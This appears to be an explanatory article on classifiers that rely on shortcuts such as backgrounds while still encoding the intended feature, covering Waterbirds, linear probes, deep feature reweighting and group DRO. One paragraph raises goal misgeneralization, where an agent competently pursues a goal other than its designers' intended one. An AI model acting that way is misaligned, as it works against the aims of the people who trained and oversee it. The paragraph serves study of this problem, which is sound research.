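# Classifiers that use a shortcut but still represent the intended feature

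## The difference between representing a feature and using it

A neural network that learns to sort photographs of birds into waterbirds and landbirds can score well by using the background, because gulls and ducks mostly appear over water and woodpeckers among trees. The designers want the answer to depend on the bird, so the bird is the intended feature, which research papers call the core feature. The background is a shortcut, or "spurious feature" in the papers, because it predicts the label in the training data but is not what the task is about. Such shortcuts are common. Image classifiers often rely on an object's texture where people rely on its shape, and *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) mentions pneumonia detectors that relied on hospital-specific metal tokens in chest X-rays.

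The bird classifier may well label a duck in a forest "landbird". The network may never have learned to tell a duck from a woodpecker, because the background made that unnecessary. Or it may have learned the difference but given the background more weight. The wrong answer is the same in both cases, so the answer alone can't show which explanation is right. The remedy depends on the explanation, because a network that never learned to recognize the bird has to learn it from new data, while one that learned it but underweights it may only need new weights in its final layer.

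The standard test case is Waterbirds. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built this data set in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* by cutting birds out of one collection of photographs and pasting them onto scenery from another. In the training images, 95% of the waterbirds appear over water and 95% of the landbirds over land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, a widely used 50-layer image network. It reached 97.3% accuracy on new images with the same mix of birds and backgrounds, but only 60.0% on the combination of bird and background where it did worst.

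### The parts of a classifier and how to measure them

*On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2022) describes a classifier as two functions applied in sequence. The first is the encoder, which consists of every layer before the last and turns an image into a list of numbers (2,048 in a ResNet-50). The second is the last layer. For each class, it multiplies each number by a weight and adds the results to get a score, and the classifier predicts the class with the highest score.

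Standard training adjusts both parts together to minimise the average loss on the training data, where the loss measures how badly a prediction misses the label. This is called empirical risk minimisation, or ERM. The average counts every image equally, so the 56 waterbirds on land carry only about 1.2% of the total weight.

Average accuracy is a poor guide here, so researchers divide the data into groups of examples that share the same label and shortcut value. Waterbirds has four groups, one for each type of bird on each type of background. Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy on the group where the classifier does worst, and it can change a lot while the average barely changes. When Sagawa and colleagues applied a strong penalty on large weights, average accuracy fell only from 97.3% to 95.7%, but worst-group accuracy fell from 60.0% to 21.3%. When they stopped training early, average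 accuracy was 93.8% and worst-group accuracy was 6.7%. Worst-group accuracy also has to be measured on images the network has not seen, because the network that scored 60.0% on new images had classified every training image correctly, including those in rare groups.

In a balanced data set, every group is equally common, so the background matches the bird half the time and carries no information about the label.

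Researchers look inside the network with probes, which are simple classifiers trained to predict a chosen property from a hidden layer's activations while the network itself stays frozen. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) compared probes to thermometers, which can take readings in many places without affecting what they measure. Their probe multiplies the activations by a matrix of weights, adds a constant for each class and converts the resulting scores into probabilities. The last layer of a classifier does the same arithmetic, but the network's answer depends on that layer and not on the probe.

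### Decodable and used

A feature is decodable from a hidden layer if a probe can predict it from that layer's activations well above chance. Decodability is more about the format of the information than its presence. As Alain and Bengio point out, no layer can add information about the image beyond what the raw pixels contain, but layers can change how easily a simple classifier can extract it. A probe's success also doesn't prove that training put the feature there. In a network for recognising handwritten digits, Alain and Bengio found that untrained layers with random weights cut the error of their probes from 8% to 2%.

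A network uses a feature if changing that feature inside the network changes the output. Belinkov's (2021) review, *Probing Classifiers*, calls the gap between representing a feature and using it a main limitation of probing. The probe is trained separately from the network, so a good probe score does not show whether the network relies on what the probe found. Belinkov cites experiments in which probes could still learn to predict a property that had the same value in every example used to train the network, and so could not help with the network's task.

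The definitions allow a feature to be decodable but unused, or used but not decodable. For example, if one number in an encoder's output tracks the bird perfectly but has zero weight in the last layer, a probe can identify the bird without error even though that number doesn't affect the classifier's output.

Conversely, a network can use a feature that a linear probe cannot find. Suppose a hidden layer contains two numbers, each +1 or −1 at random, and the feature of interest is whether they differ. Neither number alone helps predict this, so a linear probe fitted in the usual way ends up with zero weight on both and can only guess. Later layers can still compute the feature exactly. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) gives a network that does so with four hidden units. Flipping either number flips the output, which shows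 that the network uses the feature. A more flexible probe would find it, so whether a feature is decodable depends on the kind of probe. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) gives an extreme example in homomorphic encryption, a technique for computing on data while they stay encrypted. Every intermediate step depends on the hidden content, but the format is designed to keep anyone from reading it.

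This kind of gap cannot be as clean at the encoder's output, because a linear layer computes the answer from that output. If the answer follows the bird, that layer's weights already amount to a linear readout of the bird. Shortcuts involve the opposite gap, in which the bird is decodable but does not influence the answer.

In trained networks, a probe's accuracy can be a poor guide to whether the activations it reads affect the output. In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) took an image network that counts objects and copied activations from one image's processing into another's. In the final layers, probes read the count from the patches that contain objects with over 90% accuracy, yet replacing those activations left the answer unchanged. In the middle layers, probes did poorly on the same patches, but replacing the activations flipped the answer. Sharma,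 Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, found that small language models encode how deeply a bracket is nested, but that erasing the directions their probe had identified did not reduce accuracy on the harder versions of the task. These models are tiny, but *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) reports something similar in Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that handles both images and text. The direction with the strongest effect on its output distinguished two kinds of task with 54.0% accuracy, while random directions averaged 82.5%.

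Some authors define "represent" so that it includes use. Harding's criteria, as set out in *Representation in large language models* (2025), require that the system use the information for its task, and Lampinen and colleagues require both decodability and an effect on behaviour. Under either definition, a network cannot represent a feature without using it. The question about shortcuts therefore needs a weaker definition, under which a network represents a feature if the feature can be decoded from its hidden layers, whether or not the network uses it.

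### A worked example with two cues

A hypothetical encoder outputs two numbers, a bird cue and a background cue. The bird cue is +1 to indicate a waterbird and −1 to indicate a landbird, and it is correct for 90% of images (an invented figure). The background cue is +1 for water and −1 for land, and it matches the label for 95% of images, as in Waterbirds. Waterbirds and landbirds are equally common, and within each type of bird, errors in the two cues are independent.

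The last layer multiplies each cue by a weight, adds the two products and answers "waterbird" if the sum is positive. Finding the best weights is an old problem in decision theory, usually put in terms of experts of unequal reliability who vote on a yes-or-no question. Berend and Kontorovich (2013), in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, give the solution, which goes back to Nitzan and Paroush in 1982: an expert who is right with probability p should get the weight ln(p/(1−p)), the natural logarithm of the odds of being right. Here that gives

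- bird cue: ln(0.90/0.10) = ln 9 = 2.20
- background cue: ln(0.95/0.05) = ln 19 = 2.94

The weights follow from Bayes' rule. A bird cue of +1 is nine times as likely to come from a waterbird as from a landbird, and a background cue of +1 is nineteen times as likely. Because the cues are independent pieces of evidence, these ratios multiply and their logarithms add. Given enough data, standard training with logistic loss reaches the same weights, because they yield the true probability of each class.

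The weights affect the answer only when the cues conflict, and then the background's weight of 2.94 always overrides the bird's 2.20. The classifier therefore gives the same answers as a rule that uses only the background. It is right for 95% of images overall, 100% of those where the background agrees with the label, and none of the rest. The hidden layer still represents the bird cue, and a probe on that layer identifies the right type of bird 90% of the time, even in the groups where the classifier is always wrong.

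The probe has to be trained on a balanced set to show that the classifier still represents the intended feature. Training it to predict the label from the original training data would repeat the last layer's training and produce the same weights.

Suppose we freeze the encoder and fit a new last layer on a balanced set. The background predicts the label correctly half the time in this set, so its odds are 1 to 1 and its weight becomes ln 1 = 0. The bird cue keeps its weight of 2.20, and every prediction depends on it alone.

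| Group | Share of training data | Accuracy, original last layer | Accuracy, last layer refitted on a balanced set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on water | 47.5% | 100% | 90% |
| Landbird on land | 47.5% | 100% | 90% |
| Waterbird on land | 2.5% | 0% | 90% |
| Landbird on water | 2.5% | 0% | 90% |
| Training mix as a whole | 100% | 95% | 90% |

An encoder that never learned the bird and outputs only the background cue gives the same answers as the two-cue classifier on every image, so comparing their answers to ordinary or conflicting photographs cannot distinguish them. Refitting the last layer on a balanced set can, because the encoder without a bird cue provides no useful information there, and no last layer can raise its accuracy above 50%. Kirichenko and colleagues turned this refitting step into a method for real networks called deep feature reweighting.

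Both cues are present in the example by assumption, but whether a real encoder represents both is an empirical question. In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) state that the success of refitting depends on standard training having learned both features and on the last layer relying too heavily on the shortcut. LaBonte and Muthukumar call such conditions "highly nontrivial" and prove that, in one simple setting, a very strong shortcut suppresses learning of the intended feature.

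The example is also simplified in that its cues don vary in strength, so the bird never determines the answer when it conflicts with the background. In a real network, a clear duck may outweigh a vague patch of trees, which would help explain why worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 60.0% and not zero. Adding the contributions of the two cues is otherwise a fair description of this data set, since Kirichenko and colleagues found that the scores for a whole image are close to the sum of the scores for the bird alone and the background alone.

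Even in the example, the bird cue is unused only in the sense that flipping it never changes the predicted class. Flipping it does change the classifier's confidence, which is 99.4% when the cues agree and about 68% when they conflict. Anyone who reports that a network ignores a feature should therefore say which output they looked at, such as the class or the probability.

The original weights were optimal for the training data. The background is right and the bird cue wrong in 9.5% of the images, while the reverse is true in 4.5%, so following the background gives the correct label in about two thirds of the images where the cues disagree. Refitting on the balanced set lowers accuracy on the training mix by five points. The designers decided that the classifier should not use the background, but nothing in the images, labels or average loss reflects that decision.

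However, real networks can rely on a shortcut more than the statistically best classifier for the same data does. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) measured this excess reliance. Linear networks showed little of it, but a single hidden layer of nonlinear units was enough to produce it. Some networks relied more on a feature that was easier to extract even when it predicted the label less well.

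A similar gap may exist in agents, which are systems that act in pursuit of a goal. Some agents stay competent in new conditions but pursue a goal other than the one their designers trained them for, which researchers call goal misgeneralization. If a probe can read the intended goal from such an agent's hidden layers, the agent may know that goal and fail to pursue it, or the probe may have found information that doesn't affect what the agent does.

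## Evidence from removing the shortcut and retraining the last layer

One way to check whether a classifier has learned to recognise the bird is to test it, without retraining, on images with the background removed. Kirichenko and colleagues did this with four ResNet-50s pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They then trained each network in the standard way on a different version of Waterbirds. In the usual version, the background matches the bird in 95% of training images. For a 100% version, they deleted the two rare groups, waterbirds on land and landbirds on water. For a 50% version, they swapped backgrounds so that the background carried no information about the type of bird. The fourth version contained only birds on plain grey.

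They tested every network on images with ordinary scenery and on the same birds pasted onto uniform grey.

| Training images | Worst-group accuracy, ordinary backgrounds | Worst-group accuracy, grey background |
|---|---|---|
| Background matches bird in 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| Background matches bird in 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| Background matches bird in 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |
| Birds on grey only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

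On grey backgrounds there are only two groups, waterbirds and landbirds, so the worst group is whichever type of bird the network misclassifies more often.

The most surprising result comes from the 100% network, which was trained on images where the scenery always predicted the label. On ordinary images, it mislabels most birds in its worst group. But on grey backgrounds, it recognises birds about as well as the network trained on images where the scenery didn't predict the label.

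This test also indicates that the network uses the bird. The grey images pass through the original, unchanged last layer, so that layer must already give the bird some weight. Similarly, in the two-cue example, the bird cue decides every answer when the background cue is set to zero. In these networks, the bird influences the scores even when the background is present, but the background overrides it in some images, so even the network that scored 38.4% does not completely ignore the bird.

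The drop from grey to ordinary backgrounds reflects more than the shortcut. The network in the bottom row of the table could not have learned from Waterbirds that water goes with waterbirds, yet it lost 20 points when scenery was added. Unfamiliar scenery can apparently hurt a network's performance even without a shortcut in its training data. The 50% network, which was trained on images with scenery, lost less than three points. If that is a fair estimate of the effect of scenery by itself, the shortcut accounts for about 17 of the 20 points that the 95% network lost.

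Grey might also bias the classifier toward one class. Kirichenko and colleagues raise this worry about a different set of images, in which a blanked-out region can look more like one class than the other. On Waterbirds, a strong bias toward "landbird" would have lowered accuracy on waterbirds, so the worst-group accuracy of 94% makes such a bias unlikely.

They also ran the experiment in reverse, training networks to name the background while the bird served as the shortcut. With a 95% match, worst-group accuracy was 77.4% on ordinary images and 93.1% on images with the bird removed. With a 100% match, the figures were 36.1% and 92.7%. These results are close to those of the original experiment with the two features swapped. On this data set, networks therefore learn both features and can be misled by whichever one the designers treat as the shortcut, rather than having a fixed preference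 for backgrounds.

### Class scores as sums

Kirichenko and colleagues looked at the class scores to find out why removing the background works so well. They gave a trained network three versions of each test image: the full picture, the bird on grey, and the background without the bird. The scores came close to obeying a simple rule:

score(full image) ≈ score(bird alone) + score

They call this logit additivity, where a logit is a class score before it is converted into a probability. Both partial scores correlated with the full score, but the bird's score correlated more strongly. The partial scores were uncorrelated with each other, as they should be in test data where birds and backgrounds are independent.

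This example uses invented numbers to show how this produces errors. Suppose a positive score means "waterbird" and a duck contributes +3. If the forest behind it contributes −4, the total is −1 and the network answers "landbird". If the background is sparse trees that contribute −2, the total is +1 and the network answers correctly. On a grey background, only the duck's +3 remains, so the answer is also correct.

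A linear last layer doesn't guarantee this pattern, because the nonlinear encoder could have combined the bird with the background before the last layer added up the encoder's numbers. For example, the encoder might have contained a detector that responds to ducks only when there is water behind them. A grey background would then have stopped the detector from responding, and retraining the last layer could not have made it respond to ducks in forests. Additivity suggests little such mixing, at least in the combinations of numbers that the last layer reads. The evidence is a set of scatter plots from one network on one data set, so it supports an explanation of the Waterbirds results better than it supports a general rule.

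### Objects and backgrounds in ImageNet photographs

Waterbirds consists of artificial composites with one very strong correlation. In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) built a comparable test from everyday photographs. They sorted part of ImageNet into nine broad classes, such as dog, insect and vehicle, to make ImageNet-9. They then cut out the objects with a segmentation program and pasted them onto backgrounds from other photographs. The new background comes from a photograph of the same class in one version and of a randomly chosen class in another.

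Pasting leaves rough edges and traces of the old background in both versions, so the difference in accuracy between them isolates the effect of the background's class. Classifiers trained on ImageNet were 6 to 14 percentage points less accurate when the background came from a random class rather than the object's own. By choosing backgrounds deliberately, Xiao and colleagues could make a classifier predict the background's class for 87.5% of the objects.

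Kirichenko and colleagues used this collection to test the encoder of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. The network's own last layer sorts images into ImageNet's much finer classes, so they replaced it with one trained on 45,000 ordinary ImageNet-9 photographs, in which the background still helps to predict the class. The resulting classifier correctly classified 92% of objects shown alone on a black background and 86% of objects on random backgrounds.

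The gap is much smaller than on Waterbirds but in the same direction, with the classifier recognising more objects when the object is the only cue. Because the last layer was new, the 92% measures what the encoder makes available, not what the original network would have predicted.

Kirichenko and colleagues then fitted another last layer on images with random backgrounds, which improved accuracy on random backgrounds and on objects shown alone. They also replaced the background of each test image in seven ways, using other photographs, paintings and plain colours. The answer stayed the same in 92.4% of cases with the last layer fitted on random backgrounds and in 87.5% with the one fitted on ordinary photographs.

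### Deep feature reweighting, step by step

Removing a shortcut from the input is only possible when someone can separate it from the rest. A background has a boundary, but nobody can cut a person's gender out of a portrait, and deleting "never" from a sentence changes what the sentence means. Deep feature reweighting (DFR) avoids this problem by leaving the inputs alone and changing the last layer. Kirichenko and colleagues proceed as follows:

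1. Train the whole network in the standard way. This step needs no group labels.
2. Discard the last layer and freeze the encoder. Run the held-out examples through the encoder and save the numbers it outputs. Rescale each of them to have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one.
3. Draw a balanced subset of the held-out data by keeping every example from the smallest group and an equally large random sample from each of the other groups.
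4. Fit a logistic regression that predicts the label from the saved numbers, with an L1 penalty on its weights.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 ten times and average the ten sets of weights. The average is the new last layer.

For two classes, coded as y = +1 and y = −1, step 4 finds the weights w and the constant b that minimise

Σᵢ log(1 + exp(−yᵢ(w·zᵢ + b))) + λ Σⱼ |wⱼ|

Here zᵢ is the rescaled encoder output for example i. The first sum is the logistic loss, which shrinks as the score w·zᵢ + b moves further toward the correct side of zero. The second sum is the L1 penalty, which grows with the absolute size of each weight. It drives many weights to exactly zero, so the new layer ignores unneeded entries of zᵢ. The strength of the penalty, λ, is the only setting to tune. Kirichenko and colleagues try seven values between 1 and 100, fitting on one half of the held-out data and choosing the value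 with the best worst-group accuracy on the other half. They then refit on all the held-out data.

They applied the method to Waterbirds and three other standard data sets. In CelebA, the task is to classify whether the celebrity in a photograph is blond. Gender is the shortcut, since 94% of the blond people are women. In MultiNLI, the task is to decide whether one sentence contradicts another, follows from it or does neither. Words such as "never" are a shortcut because they are common in contradictions. CivilComments contains online comments to classify as toxic or not, and the shortcut is mentions of a gender, race or religion, which are more common in toxic comments. For the two text data sets, the encoder is BERT, a language model trained on books and Wikipedia.

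The balanced sets are small. Their sizes follow from the group counts that Izmailov and colleagues list, multiplying the smallest held-out group by the number of groups:

| Data set | Training examples | Smallest held-out group | Groups | Size of balanced set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 4,795 | 133 | 4 | 532 |
| CelebA | 162,770 | 182 | 4 | 728 |
| MultiNLI | 206,175 | 613 | 6 | 3,678 |
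| CivilComments (four-group version) | 269,038 | 2,111 | 4 | 8,444 |

On CelebA, the new last layer therefore learns from fewer than half a percent as many images as the network did.

With so little data, the results depend on how the last layer is retrained. On Waterbirds there are 2,048 weights for 532 examples, so an unpenalised fit can match the examples perfectly by using features unrelated to birds. Adding the penalty raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 87.7% to 92.9%. On CelebA, averaging three fits raised it from 85% to 88.6%. Kirichenko and colleagues also tried keeping all the held-out data and sampling the rare groups more often, but this reached only 67.7% on CelebA.

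The data used to retrain the last layer also have to be held out from the encoder's training. When Kirichenko and colleagues drew the balanced set from the training data, worst-group accuracy on CelebA was 80.7%, compared with 88.3% when they used held-out data. They argue that the encoder has already fitted the rare training examples, so its output for them differs from its output for new examples of the same group. A last layer fitted to the training examples, they say, therefore works less well on new ones. They plotted the encoder's output on Waterbirds and found this difference in the two rare groups.

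### Benchmark results and the comparison with group DRO

The usual yardstick for DFR is group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, which trains the whole network to do well on its worst group. In the form that Sagawa and colleagues gave it, group DRO minimises the average loss of whichever group has the highest:

minimise over networks: max over groups g of (average loss on group g)

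The algorithm keeps a weight for each group. At every step it takes a training example, multiplies the weight of that example's group by exp(η × loss), where η is a small constant, and rescales all the weights so that they sum to one. It then adjusts the network in proportion to the group's new weight. Groups with high losses therefore gain influence, and the 56 waterbirds on land can eventually have as much influence as the 3,498 landbirds on land. The drawback is that somebody has to label the group of every training example.

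Group DRO also fails if the network can memorise its training data. A network that classifies every training image correctly has almost no loss in any group, so the algorithm has nothing to correct. With default settings, Sagawa and colleagues got 76.9% worst-group accuracy from group DRO on Waterbirds and 41.1% on CelebA, where it did no better than standard training. Group DRO did better when they prevented a perfect fit. On Waterbirds, a strong penalty on large weights raised its worst-group accuracy to 84.6%, and stopping early raised it to 86.0%. The same two measures made standard training much worse.

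Adding C/√n to the loss of each group, where n is the size of the group and C is a constant, improved the penalised version further. Small groups tend to have a larger gap between training and test accuracy, and this term makes the algorithm give them more weight. On Waterbirds, the term is about eight times as large for the smallest group as for the largest. Worst-group accuracy rose to 90.5%.

Kirichenko and colleagues report the following accuracies for their own networks before and after DFR, alongside published results for group DRO. The group DRO figures for the first three data sets are Sagawa and colleagues' best results from a wider search over settings.

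| Data set | Worst group: standard | Worst group: DFR | Worst group: group DRO | Mean: standard | Mean: DFR | Mean: group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% | 91.4% | 98.1% | 94.2% | 93.5% |
| CelebA | 46.9% | 88.3% | 88.9% | 95.3% | 91.3% | 92.9% |
| MultiNLI | 65.9% | 74.7% | 77.7% | 82.8% | 82.1% | 81.4% |
| CivilComments | 55.6% | 70.1% | 69.9% | 92.1% | 87.2% | 88.9% |

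On CelebA, fitting a new last layer to a few hundred images nearly doubled worst-group accuracy. DFR does slightly better than group DRO on Waterbirds, about as well on CelebA and CivilComments, and three points worse on MultiNLI. But group DRO uses group labels for the entire training set and uses the held-out data only to choose settings, while DFR fits weights to the held-out data. When DFR draws its balanced set from the training data instead, it has the same information as group DRO and does worse on all four data sets.

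Mean accuracy fell by about four points on Waterbirds and CelebA, by five on CivilComments and by less than one on MultiNLI. Some drop is expected, as in the two-cue example, because the mean reflects the mix of examples in the training data, where the shortcut usually gives the right answer. Group DRO lowers the mean by similar amounts.

DFR only reweights the encoder's existing features, so these gains show that the encoder's output already separated the classes in the groups where the network did badly. The balanced set alone is also too small to learn the task from. When Kirichenko and colleagues trained all the layers from scratch on the balanced Waterbirds images, worst-group accuracy was 35.6%. These results don't show how much of what the encoder learned about birds came from Waterbirds and how much from its earlier training on ImageNet.

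A harder version of the experiment removed the rare groups from the encoder's training data. The CelebA encoder trained on no images of blond men, and the CivilComments encoder trained only on toxic comments that mentioned one of the listed identities and harmless comments that mentioned none of them. The new last layer was then fitted on a balanced subset of the original training data, which still included the rare groups.

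| Data set | Worst-group accuracy, encoder trained without rare groups | After refitting the last layer |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 31.9% | 89.9% |
| CelebA | 21.7% | 89.0% |
| MultiNLI | 66.0% | 73.0% |
| CivilComments | 8.4% | 66.5% |

The CivilComments network misclassified more than nine in ten comments in its worst group, far worse than guessing, yet its encoder still held enough information for a linear layer to classify two thirds of them correctly. These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that a network learns the intended feature only from examples that contradict the shortcut.

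Kirichenko and colleagues also trained the Waterbirds network with different learning rates, weight penalties and batch sizes, and with or without randomly cropping and flipping the images. Across eight combinations of these settings, worst-group accuracy ranged from 24.1% to 76.5% before DFR and from 88.0% to 93.1% after it. The network that scored 24.1% rose to 88.0%. Worst-group accuracy before DFR was therefore a very poor guide to how well the encoder represented the bird.

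Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, found a similar pattern of accuracy in a recent replication that averaged results over a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 75.8% with standard training, 89.8% with DFR and 91.0% with group DRO. They also scored how much each method's predictions differed when the same images had no background, with zero meaning no difference. Standard training scored 0.89, DFR 0.61 and group DRO 0.64. DFR corrected most of the wrong answers in the worst group, but the background still had considerable influence on the class probabilities. On UrbanCars, a data set with two shortcuts, DFR raised worst-group accuracy from 47.7% to 66.2%, a larger gain than on Waterbirds but a much lower final accuracy.

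Wang and Lu also removed the background from the input and got a worst-group accuracy of 85.7%. This is ten points above standard training but below the 94% that Kirichenko and colleagues found with grey backgrounds. The two experiments used different networks and different image edits, so it is not clear which difference explains the gap.

### Comparing the encoders from standard training and group DRO

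Izmailov and colleagues tested whether group DRO works by making the network learn better features. They applied DFR, which replaces the last layer, to networks trained with standard training and with group DRO. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 68.8% after standard training and 90.6% after group DRO with early stopping. With the last layers replaced, it was 91.1% for the standard network and 90% for the group DRO network.

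Either the encoder or the last layer could account for the 22-point difference. DFR discards both last layers and fits new ones by the same procedure on the same held-out data, so only the encoders differ. If group DRO had produced a clearer representation of birds, its network should have stayed ahead. It ended up a point behind, so its original advantage must have come from the weights in the discarded layer. The encoder from standard training represented birds about as well, but its original last layer weighted that information badly.

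The other data sets fit this account, with small deviations. FMOW contains satellite images of 62 types of building and land use, and its groups are regions of the world.

| Data set | Standard training | Standard training, then DFR | Group DRO | Group DRO, then DFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 44.0% | 89.4% | 90.6% | 91.1% |
| MultiNLI | 67.5% | 72.6% | 73.5% | 73.3% |
| CivilComments | 61.0% | 78.8% | 80.4% | 77.3% |
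| FMOW | 31.4% | 41.6% | 33.1% | 42.5% |

Retraining the last layer reduced group DRO's lead on CelebA from almost 47 points to less than two. The remaining lead may reflect a slightly better encoder, but the last layer accounts for far more of the original lead.

As a second check, the right-hand columns show the effect of refitting group DRO's last layer. If group DRO already weights its features well, refitting should help little. On every dataset except FMOW, refitting gained at most half a point, and on CivilComments it lost three points. Izmailov and colleagues attribute the FMOW exception to the dates of the satellite images. The held-out and test images are more recent than the training images, so refitting the last layer also adapts it to newer images, which helps regardless of how the encoder was trained.

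Baselines vary a lot, even for the same network on the same data. For standard training on Waterbirds, Sagawa and colleagues report 60.0%, Izmailov and colleagues 68.8%, and Kirichenko and colleagues 73.8% in the grey-background experiment and 74.9% in the benchmark. They all used a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, but with different training settings. The scores on CivilComments differ for another reason. Izmailov and colleagues divided the comments into four groups, while Kirichenko and colleagues took the worst of 16 overlapping groups, so the scores of 78.8% in one paper and 70.1% in the other can't be used to tell which version of DFR worked better. The size of an improvement is therefore meaningful only relative to the baseline in the same paper.

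When Izmailov and colleagues trained group DRO on Waterbirds without early stopping, its worst-group accuracy was only 68.5%, no better than standard training. DFR raised it to 88.2%, within two points of the early-stopped network after DFR. They suggest that networks may shift weight toward the shortcut late in training while the encoder keeps most of what it has learned about the intended feature. With standard training, worst-group accuracy after DFR similarly levelled off within about five passes through the data, even when the original classifier's accuracy later fell.

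## Limits of the last-layer retraining evidence

The accuracy of a refitted last layer depends on the encoder, the held-out examples, and the procedure that fits the weights. The encoder learned some of its features from ImageNet or books, before it was trained on the task. The held-out examples, the fitting procedure, and this pretraining could each explain part of a good result, even if the original network did not learn the intended feature from the biased training data.

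### The balance of the held-out data

LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar reported in 2023 that retraining the last layer on a held-out set with the same imbalance as the training data raised worst-group accuracy, which they called a "free lunch". If DFR works because its held-out set is balanced, this retraining should achieve nothing. In the two-cue example, it would just return the original weights. Hill and colleagues, including LaBonte and Muthukumar, set out to explain the improvement.

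Their first idea relied on neural collapse, in which the encoder's outputs for all training examples of a class move toward the class average. Most waterbirds in the training set appear over water, so the average would mainly reflect those images, and a last layer fitted to it would misclassify waterbirds on land. Held-out images don't collapse, so retraining on them might lead gradient descent toward the maximum-margin classifier, whose boundary lies as far as possible from the nearest examples. Under some conditions, that classifier also performs best on the worst group.

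Hill and colleagues' measurements didn't support this. They measured the ratio of the spread of the encoder's outputs within classes to the spread between class averages, which falls to zero under complete collapse. On four benchmarks, the ratio dropped in the first few passes through the data and then stayed roughly level, even after more than three times the usual amount of training. The retrained last layer was also still far from the maximum-margin solution after ten times the usual number of steps. The distance between the decision boundary and a group's nearest correctly classified example predicted the group's test accuracy poorly, with correlations of about 0.28 on Waterbirds and close to zero on CivilComments.

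They then varied the ratio of rare to common examples within each class from 0.05 to 1, separately for the encoder's training data and the held-out data, while keeping the amount of data constant. To make the comparison fair, they also gave the held-out examples to the networks with standard training. Retraining brought significant gains only when the held-out set was better balanced than the training set, and it tended to lower accuracy when the held-out set was less balanced. On the ordinary benchmarks, retraining on data with an unchanged mix either lowered worst-group accuracy or left it within one standard deviation.

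The "free lunch" came from details of the earlier experiments. On Waterbirds, the held-out images came from the validation set, where half of each type of bird appears on each background. On CelebA and CivilComments, a poor method of balancing the classes had weakened the original networks, so retraining had more room to improve them.

Hill and colleagues found that retraining only the last layer on data with a given balance worked about as well as training the whole network on such data, most clearly on CivilComments. An encoder can therefore learn from unbalanced data without losing much. But the information that the background is unreliable comes from the balanced examples used for retraining, not from the network itself.

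Automatic feature reweighting (AFR), which Qiu and colleagues introduced in 2023, looks like an exception. It retrains the last layer on held-out data with the same mix as the training data, and it fits the weights without group labels. In the loss, held-out example i gets the weight

ωᵢ = β(yᵢ) exp(−γ p̂ᵢ) / Σⱼ β(yⱼ) exp(−γ p̂ⱼ)

Here p̂ᵢ is the probability the original network gives the correct class, β(y) is one divided by the number of held-out examples in class y, and γ is a constant to tune. The denominator makes the weights sum to one.

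Suppose the original network gives the correct class a probability of 0.95 for a waterbird on water and 0.20 for a waterbird on land (both numbers are invented). With γ = 4, the waterbird on land gets exp(4 × 0.75), or about 20 times, the weight of the waterbird on water. In the Waterbirds training mix, waterbirds on water outnumber waterbirds on land by about 19 to 1, so the two groups end up with almost equal total weight. AFR balances the groups implicitly, using the original network's mistakes to find the rare examples. With γ = 0, AFR balances only the classes.

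### The procedure that fits the weights

Balance is not the only thing that affects which feature a last layer relies on. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, left the mix of groups alone and changed the scale of the encoder's output. Logistic regression usually comes with a penalty on the squared size of the weights. If the background varies five times as much as the bird in the encoder's output, it can shift the score by the same amount with a fifth of the weight, and so with a twenty-fifth of the penalty. Written in terms of directions that have been rescaled to equal variance, the penalty is

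τ Σₖ vₖ² / λₖ

where τ sets its strength, vₖ is the weight on direction k after rescaling, and λₖ is the direction's original variance. Directions with a large variance are therefore cheap to use. Holstege and colleagues show that the maximum-margin classifier has the same preference.

Whitening removes this advantage by rotating and rescaling the encoder's output so that all directions have the same variance and no two are correlated. On Waterbirds, it raised worst-group accuracy by 13.5 points for a last layer fitted with balanced classes but no group labels. Rescaling each coordinate of the output separately, as DFR does, leaves the correlations in place, and in this test its accuracy was about ten points lower than with no rescaling. Whitening also improved DFR and AFR on Waterbirds. On MultiNLI, it made no significant difference to the ordinary fit, perhaps because negation words don't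 correspond to high-variance directions.

Accuracy after retraining is only a lower bound on what a linear layer could extract from the encoder. A low score may reflect a poor fit, so it doesn't prove that the intended feature is missing.

### Features that predate the task

Izmailov and colleagues also applied DFR to pretrained encoders that had never trained on the task, to find out how much encoders learn from it. These included ConvNext, a newer type of convolutional network pretrained on ImageNet-22k (a larger version of ImageNet), and DeBERTa, a successor to BERT.

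| Data set and encoder | Worst group after DFR, pretraining only | Worst group after DFR, trained on the task |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, ResNet-50 | 88.2% | 92.9% |
| Waterbirds, ConvNext Large | 94% | 94.3% |
| MultiNLI, BERT-Base | 37.4% | 73.8% |
| MultiNLI, DeBERTa-Large | 61.8% | 84.8% |

On Waterbirds, most of what DFR recovers was already in the network before it was trained on any Waterbirds images. This is unsurprising for ConvNext, because its pretraining data, ImageNet-22k, has many of the same bird species among its classes. On CelebA, a larger ConvNext reached 88.3% with pretraining alone, compared with 92.2% for the best encoder trained on the task. Izmailov and colleagues conclude that Waterbirds should not be the main test of whether a training method produces good features.

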